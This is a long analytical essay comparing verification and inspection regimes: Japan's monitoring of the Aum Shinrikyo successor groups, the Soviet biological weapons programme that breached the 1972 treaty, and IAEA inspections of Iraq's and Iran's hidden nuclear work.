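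The Commission can also add items to the list. Its January 2024 decision requires the groups to report the rank of each ordained member, the people responsible for their websites, and any business they effectively run, even if it is in someone else's name.

For groups that do not cooperate, the Commission can make a stronger order, lasting up to six months, that closes premises and forbids gifts of money or property. It can do this if it finds the group dangerous, or if the group makes the danger hard to judge by withholding reports or refusing inspections. In the second case, officials can act without proving that the group is dangerous.

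However, the law probably would not have helped against Aum in its early years. Aum's failed attempts at mass poisoning might have been enough to bring it under such a law, but officials did not know about them. Even after the Matsumoto attack, officials would first have had to establish that Aum was responsible, which took them a long time. Other governments could copy the inspections and the six-month orders, but they would need a different trigger to watch a group before it attempted a mass killing.

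### What inspectors find

The Commission first placed Aum under observation on 28 January 2000 and had renewed the term eight times by January 2024. Aleph is the largest of the three main groups today. A smaller group around Misako Yamada, a former Aleph executive, left it in 2015. The third, Hikari no Wa ("Circle of Light"), follows Fumihiro Joyu, who held office in Aum at the time of the attacks.

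The agency carried out 106 inspections at 129 places, counting repeat visits, and received 11 reports between the January 2024 renewal and the end of October 2026, according to agency figures published by 日本時事新聞. The pace was similar in the previous term, for which the agency's October 2023 summary recorded 102 inspections at 112 places and 11 reports.

Inspectors visited about seven in ten of the groups' known sites in 2025, up from under a third in 2009, mostly because the groups have far fewer dwellings. In 2009, by the agency's count, inspectors visited 32 different sites, when the groups had 31 main facilities and about 80 dwellings. According to the government's report to parliament for 2025, inspectors visited 25 different sites, out of 30 main facilities and about five dwellings.

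The agency's inspections are thorough but infrequent at any one site. On 27 October 2026, nine investigators spent more than seven hours in Aleph's Yokohama premises and found photographs of Asahara and recordings of his sermons. It was the agency's twenty-seventh inspection there, or about one for each year the law has been in force. The government of Saitama prefecture published the results of three inspections from late 2021 (埼玉県, 2022). The agency had described its findings at all three sites with the same sentence about photographs and teaching materials.

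Such an inspection would very probably have exposed Aum's plant near Mount Fuji. It would be less likely to expose a small laboratory in an unreported flat, and Aum made its sarin in laboratories, not at the plant.

The groups resist inspection. The agency's December 2025 annual review describes members who delay opening the door, film the investigators or answer that they have no duty to reply. The agency has filed criminal complaints over the worst incidents. In 2016 an ordained member hid lists of members' names in a lay follower's bag to get them out of the building, and in 2019 someone hid laptops under bedding. The agency also says that in 2025 Aleph removed materials from several sites to keep them from inspectors. These incidents show that the groups had something to hide, but not that it was connected with weapons, since they might also want to keep members' names and financial details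 from the police, creditors and employers.

### What Aleph does not report

Aleph has stopped properly filling in its quarterly reports, which are supposed to supply information that a yearly visit can't. The Commission's order of 4 September 2026 lists what was missing from the reports due that February and May. Aleph had left out Asahara's widow and second son, whom the Commission regards as officers, as well as members under twenty, some lay members and the ranks of ordained members. It had also left out three premises, eight businesses and at least ten bank accounts. The Commission had found similar omissions a year earlier.

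The three missing premises are undeclared sites, and they matter more than a missing rank because inspectors can't visit a place they don't know about. Officials evidently found these three, since the order counts them, but nobody can say how many others they have not found.

Aleph seems to have stopped reporting some of its assets to keep money from Aum's victims, to whom it owes compensation. 公安調査庁's *内外情勢の回顧と展望2018* (2018) reported that the successor groups together held more than a billion yen in October 2017, based on their own declarations, but had paid the victims' fund only about 54 million yen in the year to November. A body representing the victims then sued for unpaid compensation. Aleph stopped reporting the assets of its businesses in February 2020, and a Supreme Court decision that November made the debt final. The agency believes Aleph is hiding money from these creditors,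 and its chart of July 2025 shows the declared assets falling sharply from 2020.

If this explanation is right, Aleph's reports were fairly informative while it had little to lose by telling the truth, and became much less so once honesty could cost it hundreds of millions of yen. The maximum fine for obstructing an inspection is one two-thousandth of the sum the groups declared in 2017. A group that was making a weapon would have even stronger reasons to leave things out.

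The inspectors also seem to have been slow to learn who was in charge. According to the agency, Asahara's second son has helped run Aleph since about 2014, with the title of "guru". He supposedly gave instructions through online meetings and revealed his position only to executives and some ordained members. The agency tried to inspect his home in March 2025 and published its account of his role that year. It may have had suspicions earlier, but by its own dating, detection took about eleven years, even though its investigators were visiting the group throughout that time.

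The son disputes all of this. Jiji Press' *Ex-Aum Leader's 2nd Son Seeks Damages from Govt* (2026) quotes his statement to the Tokyo District Court: "I have never been a member of Aleph." In May 2025 he asked the court to confirm this and to rule that the agency has no right to inspect his home. He is also seeking three million yen in damages. The government calls him Aleph's de facto ruler. When police searched the apartment in April 2025, after his mother had refused the inspection, they found tens of millions of yen in cash, photographs of Asahara and textbooks on his doctrine. Those items fit the government's account, but they do not establish the son's role, because he shared the apartment with his mother, who has received 400,000 yen a month from Aleph since about 2002.

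### Closing the premises

The agency first asked for a stronger order in October 2021 and withdrew the request when Aleph handed in a report. That was the only time the threat of an order was enough. The agency has made eight more requests since January 2023, and the Commission has granted an order each time, always forbidding gifts. The agency's annual review describes how the closures grew and how Aleph responded.

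| Order | What the Commission closed | What Aleph did next |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | All of four sites, and the workplaces and training halls at nine others | Moved its belongings from the halls into corridors and carried on |
| September 2023 | Nearly everything except bedrooms at the nine | Stopped activity there, obtained other premises and vehicles, and held seminars at sites that were still open |
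| March 2024 | Parts of three more sites, making sixteen in all | Sent ordained members out in vehicles to teach lay followers |
| September 2024 | A training hall at one of the three | Residents asked the agency whether living in the hall would break the order |
| March 2025 | The same places | Ordained members moved from one outside property to another, and Asahara's widow drove away from an inspection |

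The orders have run without a break since 21 March 2023. The latest took effect on 21 September 2026, covers fifteen sites, and will bring the total to four years. Aleph did not attend the hearing.

These closures have weakened Aleph. It has held no intensive seminar for lay members on its own premises since the spring of 2023, and that September it told them to stay away. The agency says recruitment has slowed and more people have left. Even so, the groups' combined membership fell only about 3%, from about 1,650 to about 1,600. The orders seem to have deterred possible recruits much more than existing members, although the agency may now find it harder to count followers who never visit a hall.

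The closures have also moved activity to places where inspectors see less of it. Aleph tells lay members to practise at home, and broadcasts events to them online from its vehicles. Investigators can enter halls that Aleph manages, but followers' homes are not ordinarily Aleph's property. Opponents of bans predict roughly this kind of displacement, although Aleph remains legal and only some of its buildings are closed. In July 2025 the agency asked the Commission to stop Aleph from buying or renting new property in specified areas, but the Commission left that out of its September order.

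Aleph is therefore now under some of the restrictions that the ban Japan rejected in 1997 would have imposed. The 1952 law would have stopped Aum from raising funds and training together, and Aleph now may not accept gifts or use most of its halls. The agency failed in 1997 because it could not prove future danger, but since 2023 it has only had to show that Aleph's failure to report fully makes the danger hard to judge. The Commission seems uneasy about relying on closures. In its statement of 4 September 2026, it acknowledged that the orders heavily restrict basic rights and repeated that full reporting matters most. Eight orders have not produced full reports, apparently because Aleph would rather lose its halls than disclose its accounts.

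### Whether surveillance has prevented an attack

Neither Aum nor its successors have carried out another mass killing since March 1995. The 1999 law may have contributed, but there are other good explanations. Courts convicted 190 people connected with the group, and the state executed thirteen of them in July 2018, according to 宗教情報リサーチセンター (2018), a Japanese centre for research on religion. Those executed included Asahara and his chemists Tsuchiya and Nakagawa. Aum also lost its land and plant in bankruptcy. It had about 4,000 members at the end of 1989 and grew further after that, but its successors had about 1,500 in Japan twenty years later.

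The dates also make it hard to give the law most of the credit, because surveillance under it began only in January 2000. For about four years before that, after the attempted attacks of 1995, the group was legal and no special inspectorate visited it, yet it did not kill on a large scale. The police still watched it closely, but the prosecutions and the loss of money seem to have been enough. From 2020 the quality of Aleph's reports got worse, and again no attack followed. Either the inspections were enough without honest reports, or Aleph was not planning anything.

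No similar group under a full ban exists for comparison, so the case can't show whether a ban would have worked better or worse. It does show that a state, once it has removed the people who knew how to make the weapons, can keep a hostile organisation legal and inspect it for more than 25 years without a disaster.

### The dispute over continuing danger

The agency has kept to its view that the danger persists. In 2006 its director-general said that the group could repeat its atrocities (Ueno, 2006, *Doomsday cult dangerous, says security chief*, Reuters). The Commission said in January 2021 that Asahara's execution had not changed the groups' activities, and the agency said in November 2026 that the groups were as dangerous as before. The agency argues that Asahara still has absolute influence over all three groups, that they keep teachings which encourage murder, that Joyu is still an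 officer, and that they keep the closed command structure of the 1990s. These are conditions in which Aum's members once obeyed orders to kill, which is a reason to keep watching the groups. But they are not evidence of weapons, chemicals or a plan, and they provide little evidence of how likely an attack is.

Hikari no Wa has the strongest complaint. Joyu says that belief in Asahara's teaching was a complete mistake and that his group is a class in philosophy, not a religion. The agency replies that this is a disguise, and cites the Buddhist pictures on the group's walls and its monthly tours of shrines and temples that Joyu once linked to Asahara. It treats Aleph's open devotion to Asahara as a sign of danger, but it also treats Hikari no Wa's rejection of him as hidden devotion. Joyu's resignation would remove one of the four grounds for surveillance, but it is hard to see what his group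 could do about the others. The agency both gathers the evidence and asks for the renewal, which gives some weight to the old suspicion that it needs Aum to justify its existence.

The courts have mostly sided with the state. All three groups challenged the 2021 renewal and lost. Their cases against the 2024 renewal were still before the Tokyo District Court at the end of 2025. In December 2024 the same court dismissed a claim for damages over the first closure order.

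Judges were more sceptical in a case about Asahara's ashes, which the state refused to give to his second daughter for fear that followers would make a shrine of them. The district court ruled for the daughter in 2024, finding the danger only an abstract possibility, according to am730 (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper. The High Court also ruled for her in February 2026, but accepted that the successor groups' danger "has not been eliminated", as News On Japan's *Remains of Executed Aum Leader to Be Returned to Daughter* reports. The High Court relied on her promise never to give those groups the ashes.

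On 2 November 2026 the agency asked for a ninth renewal, as Kyodo News also reported. The current term ends on 31 January 2027, and the Commission made all eight earlier renewals in January. This time the agency also wants the groups to report how they collect money and goods. According to The Japan Times' *State to continue watching Aum*, it made a similar demand in the winter of 2005–06, for reports on the group's profit-making businesses. Aleph now omits those businesses, among other things, from its reports.

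## The Soviet biological weapons programme after the 1972 treaty

The Biological Weapons Convention banned an entire class of weapons, but it gave nobody the kind of powers over member states that Japanese officials have over Aleph, whose premises they can enter and whose accounts they can demand. The Soviet Union signed the convention in April 1972, a few months after approving a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme. Foreign governments were suspicious from about 1980 but had no convincing account of the programme until a senior scientist defected in 1989.

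### What the treaty forbade

Members of the Convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents and toxins of kinds or in amounts that no peaceful purpose would justify. They also give up the weapons and equipment for delivering them. The test for agents and toxins combines type, quantity and purpose, as Tuzmukhamedov (2021) explains in a legal introduction for the United Nations. A laboratory may keep a deadly microbe to make a vaccine, and the treaty does not ban research on defences.

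The 1972 treaty has no verification system. A member that suspects another of a violation can consult that country or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty relied on an existing international inspectorate. In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, testimony based on the history he wrote with Raymond Zilinskas, Leitenberg (2014) says that Britain's original draft included on-site verification and a ban on research. The Americans and Soviets removed both when they negotiated the final text.

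### A programme that was already secret

The Soviet programme began in 1928. At the end of 1971 the Communist Party's Central Committee approved its expansion, mainly to apply the new methods of molecular genetics to weapons. In 1973 the government set up Biopreparat, which it presented as a civilian medical organisation. Its institutes also did real medical work, and their civilian status gave the weapons research legal cover. The ministries of defence, agriculture and health ran the rest of the programme.

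According to Leitenberg, these bodies had between 40 and 50 facilities, as well as a military test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight plants were ready to make thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book, gives a figure of 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff.

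The Soviet Union had already kept its biological weapons work secret for more than forty years when the treaty took effect in March 1975 and made it illegal, so the ban did not drive the work into hiding. Possessing such weapons had been lawful until then. The main earlier agreement, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, prohibited only their use, as *Verification of Biological and Toxin Weapons Disarmament* (Meselson, Kaplan and Mokulsky, 1991) points out. The ban may have changed how the Soviet Union hid the work, since the country created Biopreparat after signing the treaty. However, a programme built on molecular genetics would have needed civilian biologists even without a ban.

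Keeping biological weapons legal would probably not have let inspectors in either. Both superpowers held nuclear weapons lawfully, yet their 1970s agreements to limit them relied on satellites and other remote monitoring, without access to each other's territory. Without the unverified ban, the Soviet biological programme would probably still have been secret, but it would have been legal.

American deception may have encouraged the Soviet effort. The United States renounced biological weapons in November 1969, but a double agent it controlled kept telling the Soviets that its programme continued in secret. Officials shut the operation down by mid-1971. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports Leitenberg and Zilinskas's suggestion that such stories may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. In testimony two years later, Leitenberg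 concluded from interviews with former officials that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both judgements could be right, because false reports might have influenced work on one weapon without affecting that decision. Leitenberg also noted that Central Committee documents never mention the operation, but those documents date from 1986 to 1992, so they are weak evidence about a decision taken in 1971.

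The history gives some support to Joy's argument that a biological weapon is much easier to copy once someone has invented it. Leitenberg found that nearly every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something already visible in the earlier American programme, and that the US Defense Department had carelessly published technical details. The history also partly fits Merkle's prediction, since the Americans gave up the work and the less scrupulous Soviet government continued. But the United States gave it up before the treaty existed, so the treaty did not create the imbalance.

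### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, an anthrax epidemic killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million now called Yekaterinburg. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, the military did not tell even the local health authorities what had happened, though this knowledge might have helped them save more lives. News leaked abroad that autumn. After Western newspapers reported the epidemic in early 1980, Soviet journals published the official explanation that people had eaten or touched meat from infected animals.

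Local doctors confirmed anthrax on 11 April, and the authorities handed out antibiotics and offered vaccination. They also put up posters warning about uninspected meat and burned meat confiscated at road checkpoints. The warnings and the burning fitted the official explanation but could not help people who had already inhaled the bacteria.

American government agencies believed that spores had escaped from a military microbiology facility in the city, but independent scientists were less sure. Matthew Meselson, a biologist at Harvard, had been asking to send investigators, and in 1986 Soviet officials invited him to Moscow to meet four doctors who had dealt with the outbreak. Two of the doctors visited the United States in 1988 and described 96 cases, 79 of them intestinal and 17 affecting the skin. Meselson and several colleagues thought the account plausible but wanted more evidence.

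The account was persuasive partly because some of it was true. Animals south of the city had died of anthrax, and the disease had been present in the region since before 1917. Outsiders needed access to patients, records and the city to test the rest, and the Soviet government controlled that access.

Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues gained access to Sverdlovsk only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) describes their two visits, in June 1992 and August 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team worked from a list of the dead that the Russian government had used to compensate families. They compared it with gravestones, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and interviews with relatives and survivors.

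They then plotted where 66 of the patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April. After they placed three people at home rather than at work, 60 fell within a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres south from the military facility. Five patients who lived and worked elsewhere had attended army reserve classes inside the strip, starting on Monday 2 April. Livestock had died in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction for most of 2 April, and rarely did again that month. The first people and animals fell ill two or three days later.

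This is strong evidence, because the patients' movements, the animal deaths and the wind all point to the same place and day. Contaminated meat would not explain why the victims were along the path of the wind. However, Meselson and colleagues could not establish what the facility had been doing or what caused the release. Its officials said they had been developing a vaccine, which the treaty allows. Proof of the leak showed that the official story about meat was a lie, but it did not by itself establish that there was a weapons programme.

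### What a defector supplied

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in late October 1989. David Kelly, a British microbiologist, took part in all the site visits that followed. In *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002), he writes that Britain and the United States had collected much worrying intelligence by the mid-1980s but needed Pasechnik's evidence before their leaders would take up the matter. The Federation of American Scientists says Pasechnik revealed a programme ten times larger than either country's intelligence services had estimated.

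The two governments asked Moscow in March 1990 to end the programme, and raised it up to fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, repeatedly denied that it existed. Leitenberg says Politburo papers prove that Gorbachev knew about it. The leadership had been discussing the programme since November 1986, when it considered destroying the stockpiles and keeping the rest of the programme.

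Detection came about fourteen and a half years after the treaty took effect in March 1975, or about ten years after if the intelligence of the mid-1980s counts as detection. That intelligence had not persuaded political leaders to act. The treaty had no body to receive Pasechnik's information, so the discovery depended on him reaching a government willing to pursue it.

Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme, yet fourteen years passed before an insider of Pasechnik's rank defected. This is a poor record for defection as a means of detection. A smaller project would have fewer potential defectors, and authorities cannot control when someone defects. Pasechnik also knew only part of the programme. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who defected in 1992, had a better overview. He had taken part in the first site visits for the Soviet side and confirmed that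 his colleagues had deceived the visitors.

But defectors knew what the work was for, which is hard to learn by looking at a laboratory. Kelly says the visiting teams relied on intelligence, including satellite images and the defectors' accounts, to decide where to go and to judge what their hosts told them.

### Why the visits were inconclusive

Under Western pressure, Gorbachev invited British and American experts to visit Biopreparat. Long negotiations over the terms gave the staff time to clean up and prepare explanations before the experts visited four institutes in January 1991. At Obolensk, officials closed parts of the main laboratory, claiming that quarantine rules required it. At Koltsovo, technicians admitted doing smallpox research, but senior officials contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute, the hosts said that test chambers were for agricultural projects.

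In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted that the Soviet programme had existed and had continued until that March. He had been the Communist Party chief in the Sverdlovsk region during the outbreak. In May a newspaper quoted him as saying that the KGB had admitted military work had caused it. That September, Russia agreed to let the British and Americans visit any non-military biological site. They visited four sites in October 1993 and January 1994, including Obolensk, which they had visited before.

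At the other three sites, Kelly reports, inspectors found signs of activity since 1975, including large production plants in hardened buildings and space for equipment to fill weapons. They also found much stricter containment than the current work required, but no "smoking gun". Each of the sites they visited in Russia could have served either peaceful or military purposes. A vaccine factory also grows dangerous microbes and needs safe rooms, so inspectors cannot tell from its machinery what its owners intend. They can look for a mismatch between a building's capacity and its declared use, but the owner can offer an innocent explanation or say that the equipment is left over from the past.

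Soviet inspectors exploited the same ambiguity in December 1991, when they toured American sites that had once made biological weapons. They saw derelict filling lines and old storage bunkers, and claimed that the United States was keeping the capability in reserve. Kelly considers this an obvious attempt to match the Western accusations. But he concedes that intelligence and politics also influenced how the West interpreted the Russian sites, and that experts disagreed widely on whether the programme was active, dormant or beyond revival.

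The conditions of the visits made the ambiguity worse. Rules agreed later limited each visit to two days, and a legal definition of "site" kept the teams out of neighbouring buildings that might have explained what they saw. A host can restrict access to protect genuine secrets, but inspectors have to trust it to use the restrictions honestly. A visit can go well when the host cooperates. Kelly judged that Evans Medical, a company in Liverpool, had shown its Russian visitors that it had never done forbidden work, although he worked for the British government and was hardly neutral.

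American industry reacted differently. The drug company Pfizer was so worried about its commercial secrets that it admitted Russian inspectors in 1994 only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly thinks the industry's anger over the visits contributed to the United States' rejection in July 2001 of a draft agreement that would have added verification to the treaty. *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002) reports that, less than two hours before a conference later that year was due to close, the American delegation proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate.

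### What secrecy cost the programme

In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that making biological weapons is harder than people generally assume, and that secrecy adds to the difficulty. Written procedures often leave out the small adjustments that make them work, and another laboratory usually learns these from someone who comes and demonstrates them. A secret programme restricts such contact by dividing its staff into separate teams and limiting what each may know. A team may then struggle with a problem that another has already solved, and skills may disappear when the people who have them leave.

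*Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) discusses her book of the same title, which applies this argument to several programmes. In the Soviet case, she finds that secrecy, rigid central planning, shortages and political interference led staff to focus on following correct procedures and sometimes to fake results. Similarly, Aum's biologists lacked skills they needed and made mistakes that nobody could check.

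The Soviet programme's achievements partly fit her account. After nearly two decades of work on molecular genetics, its stockpiles in 1990 still consisted of older strains that had not been genetically modified. Leitenberg also found no evidence that it had missiles able to carry biological weapons to the continental United States. Scientific problems and the poor organisation of the Soviet economy could explain some of this, and there is no similar Soviet programme without secrecy to compare it with.

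Even so, the programme tested thirteen agents and systems to deliver them, and could have supplied a major war. Eden and colleagues cite a press report, based on a defector's warnings, that it produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria. That report is weaker evidence than Leitenberg's account of the programme's capacity, but both describe an operation far beyond anything Aum managed. Secrecy did not stop the Soviet Union from making weapons, partly because it already knew how to make the older kinds before the ban. It could also make up for the inefficiency with staff and money that a private group does not have.

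A comparison with the United States also suggests that secrecy was not decisive. The American programme was lawful until the government ended it, yet Ouagrham-Gormley describes it as feeble because it had low priority, poor coordination and repeated reorganisations. Its lawful status did not make up for this lack of political support, while the Soviet programme had enough support to offset the serious difficulties that secrecy caused.

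Secrecy also weakened the Soviet government's control over the programme. Military officials habitually lied about it to Gorbachev and the Politburo. Yeltsin promised to close it and dismiss the officers in charge, but he left them in their posts. In September 1992 Britain and the United States said that the work was continuing. When a government hides a programme from foreigners, its own leaders may also be unable to inspect it or shut it down easily.

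### What the unverified ban achieved

The treaty failed to stop the largest biological weapons programme that any state is known to have run. It also did little to expose the programme, since it provided no inspectors and no protected way for a scientist to report a violation. But it gave Britain and the United States a legal basis for complaining that the Soviet Union had broken a promise, and not only that its work was dangerous.

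The complaints had some results. Kelly credits the visits and talks with encouraging Yeltsin's admission and influencing Russia's decision to give up the right it had reserved to retaliate with biological weapons. Staff dismantled some equipment at Obolensk, and other Biopreparat plants changed their work. American and European aid later paid to convert many of the civilian facilities, and gave outsiders enough access to confirm that their work was legitimate. The treaty was only partly responsible for these changes. The Soviet collapse had left the institutes short of money, and Kelly attributes some of the conversion to economic need.

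The treaty may have had more effect on other states. It has 189 members, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention*, and some of them might otherwise have sought these weapons. But many may never have wanted them, as with the nuclear treaty. The Soviet case shows only that the ban did not deter a powerful state that had already decided to continue.

Regular inspections from 1975 might have forced the Soviet Union to close or disguise its largest plants, and inspectors would have had years to notice inconsistencies. But the Soviet government might have refused to sign a treaty that allowed inspections. In 2002, Kelly doubted that any available procedure could establish whether Russia had permanently given up biological weapons.

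Governments have still not agreed on what a system for verifying the treaty should do, and *Verifying the BWC* (2023), from the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, finds no clear agreement even on what verification means. Dando and Whitby (2025) think the treaty is unlikely to be strengthened quickly, and that strengthening it would probably require declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemical weapons. When Leitenberg testified in 2014, Russia's three main military biological laboratories were still closed to outsiders, who could not know whether the programme had ended.

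## Iraq and Iran: inspections, air strikes and hidden nuclear work

Unlike the biological weapons treaty, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty relies on a standing inspectorate. Iraq and Iran both joined the treaty and let inspectors in, but they also did nuclear work that they did not report. Inspectors therefore knew the reported work well and knew very little about the rest. Foreign air forces later bombed sites that the inspectors had been visiting, in Iraq in 1981 and in Iran in 2025. People still disagree about whether the bombing reduced the danger or only made it harder to detect.

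### What the inspectors count

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains how they work. A state without nuclear weapons declares how much nuclear material it has and where it keeps it. Inspectors measure the material themselves, check the layout of each plant, and use surveillance equipment between visits. If their measurements agree with the state's accounts, they can conclude that nobody has diverted declared material to a weapon. They check the most dangerous material most often. The agency's guidelines call for monthly verification of highly enriched uranium, according to Reuters' *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025).

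The agency concentrates on material because making it is the hardest part of a weapons programme to hide. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the isotope that a bomb needs, and raising that share, which is called enrichment, takes a large plant. A state can instead produce plutonium in a reactor and extract it from the used fuel. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* points out that both routes involve detectable emissions or large, visible buildings, whereas a state could assemble the weapon itself in a small laboratory.

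However, checking a state's accounts can't reveal a plant that the state has left out of them. Before the 1990s the agency seldom looked for such plants. Its standard agreement, negotiated in the early 1970s, limited routine inspections to agreed points within declared sites. West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries wanted this limit to protect their companies' secrets and reduce the burden of inspection. The agency could request a "special inspection" elsewhere, but it had never used this power to search a suspected secret site. A request would have meant accusing a member government of lying, and the agency had no intelligence service to supply the evidence. Baker finds that this system repeatedly missed undeclared sites, although each government abandoned its programme, or outsiders discovered it, before it had produced a weapon.

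### Iraq's reactor and the programme that followed

Iraq ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. In the 1970s it bought a large research reactor, known as Osirak, from France and began installing it at the Tuwaitha research centre, near Baghdad. Israel feared that Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium, and on 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed it before it started operating. French technicians were still working at Tuwaitha, and IAEA inspectors had been visiting the site. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

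Iraq then began a secret effort to enrich uranium, led by Jafar Dhia Jafar, a physicist whom the regime had been holding in detention. He chose an electromagnetic method that the United States had used during the Second World War and later dropped because it was inefficient. Iraq accepted this slow and expensive process partly because it was easier to hide. It could build much of the equipment itself, so it relied less on foreign purchases that might attract attention. Later in the 1980s Iraq also worked on centrifuges, which are more efficient, with help from foreign suppliers.

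Inspectors continued to visit Tuwaitha, usually twice a year, and found the declared reactor fuel in place. Iraqi scientists were doing research for the secret programme in other buildings on the same site. The inspectors had no routine right to enter those buildings, or to visit the undeclared enrichment plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. Their findings were correct but covered only what Iraq had chosen to show them. Tuwaitha's status as a lawful research centre also helped to hide the secret programme, because such a centre had good reason to employ nuclear physicists.

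After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq started a crash programme to make a bomb from reactor fuel that inspectors had been counting. Inspectors found the fuel still in place that November. The war of early 1991 ended the project before Iraq could finish it.

Iraq's defeat gave inspectors powers that no ordinary member had ever accepted. The ceasefire terms of April 1991 required Iraq to disclose its programme and let inspectors go anywhere. Iraq's first declaration left out the enrichment work, but a defector described the equipment. In June, inspectors photographed lorries carrying the equipment away while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Outsiders learned of the crash programme only in 1995, when Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had overseen Iraq's weapons industries, fled to Jordan. The enrichment programme went undetected for about ten years, even though inspectors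 regularly visited a site where some of the work was going on.

### Whether the 1981 strike helped

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist, argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the strike turned a slow, visible effort into a determined, hidden one. She used Iraqi sources to reconstruct decisions that outsiders had previously guessed at. In her account, Iraq was interested in a weapons option before 1981 but had no programme to build a bomb. The reactor was poorly suited to making one, because French staff and international inspectors would probably have noticed any misuse. The attack led Saddam to commit people and money to a secret programme, and ten years later Iraq was close to being able to make a weapon.

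In her account, Iraq was still delayed, because it had to take a harder and slower route without the reactor and it ran the new programme badly. Defenders of the strike think this delay was its main achievement. Iraq never replaced Osirak, and it had no nuclear weapon when it invaded Kuwait nine years after the strike. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the 1991 war, thanked the Israeli air force commander who had planned the raid and said it had made that war easier.

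The disagreement is about what Iraq would have done with an intact reactor. If the French and the inspectors had stayed, Iraq could hardly have made much plutonium without someone raising the alarm, but the warning would have helped only if other governments had acted on it. Roger Richter, an IAEA inspector who resigned after the strike, told American senators that inspections could not have prevented Iraq from using the reactor for weapons. The crash programme of 1990 gives his view some support, since it shows that Saddam was willing to seize inspected material once he thought he needed a bomb. It is weaker evidence about his intentions in 1981, because by 1990 he had spent years paying for a weapons programme and faced a war with the United States.

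The effect of the strike is also hard to separate from that of Iraq's war with Iran, which had begun the previous September. The war gave Saddam separate reasons to want a more powerful weapon, and he might have started a secret programme even if Israel had not bombed the reactor. Braut-Hegghammer's Iraqi sources are the best evidence of what changed after the attack, though the scientists among them had some reason to describe their earlier work as harmless.

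The strike probably delayed an Iraqi bomb in the short term but made one more likely in the longer term. The 1991 war and the inspections that followed ended the programme, so the fact that Iraq never got the bomb doesn't show that the strike worked. The bombing in that war was also less effective than it first appeared. Allied planners knew of only a few of the nuclear sites when the war started, and aircraft could destroy only the sites they knew about. Inspectors afterwards identified about twenty, and needed unusual powers to find the ones the planners had missed.

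Syria is a counterexample to the idea that bombing drives a state to try harder in secret. Syria belonged to the treaty but built an undeclared reactor in its eastern desert. Israel destroyed the building on 6 September 2007. Syria cleared the ruins and denied that the building had been a reactor, although the IAEA concluded in 2011 that it very probably had been. There is no public evidence that Syria responded with a larger secret programme.

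Several differences could explain this. Syria had relied on North Korean help, so it may have had few scientists able to start again. From 2011, a civil war took up the government's money and attention. Syria had also hidden its reactor from the beginning, so bombing it did not punish Syria for allowing inspections, whereas Iraq could conclude from the attack on Osirak that admitting inspectors had not protected its reactor. Two strikes on such different countries can't establish a general rule about how states respond.

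### The Additional Protocol

Baker says Iraq's near success led governments to greatly strengthen nuclear inspections. Their main reform was the Additional Protocol of 1997, an optional extra agreement. A state that accepts it reports on more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, and some research without nuclear material. Inspectors can enter any building on a declared nuclear site at short notice and take samples that may reveal traces of past work. They can also ask to visit other places when a state's information is incomplete or inconsistent.

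At Tuwaitha, this would have allowed inspectors into the neighbouring buildings. Finding Tarmiya would have been harder, because the protocol does not let inspectors search a country at will, and they still need a reason to ask about a particular place. According to Baker, they find suspect sites through their own limited analysis and through tips that national intelligence agencies choose to give them. A state determined to cheat may also refuse the protocol.

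Baker finds no known major failure in a state that had accepted both the standard agreement and the protocol. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because nobody can count violations that have stayed secret, and Baker knows of only a few serious attempts. The states that accept the protocol may also be the ones with the least to hide. Even so, the reform dealt with the weakness that Iraq had exploited. Baker studied this record because some people want similar checks in treaties on AI.

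### Iran, exposed in 2002 and 2009

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group announced that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Under the reporting rule Iran followed at the time, a state normally had to give the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) details of a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive. Building Natanz without telling the IAEA was therefore not automatically a violation, and the plant could be legal and unobserved for a time. But Iran had broken other rules. In 2003 the IAEA reported that Iran had been working on centrifuges for eighteen years and had failed to declare some of the nuclear material it used.

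PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* notes that the IAEA and Western governments believe Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003. Iran has always denied this. The exposure of Natanz may have helped end that programme, but the American invasion of neighbouring Iraq in 2003 gave Iran's leaders another reason for caution. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol provisionally, and did so from December 2003 until February 2006.

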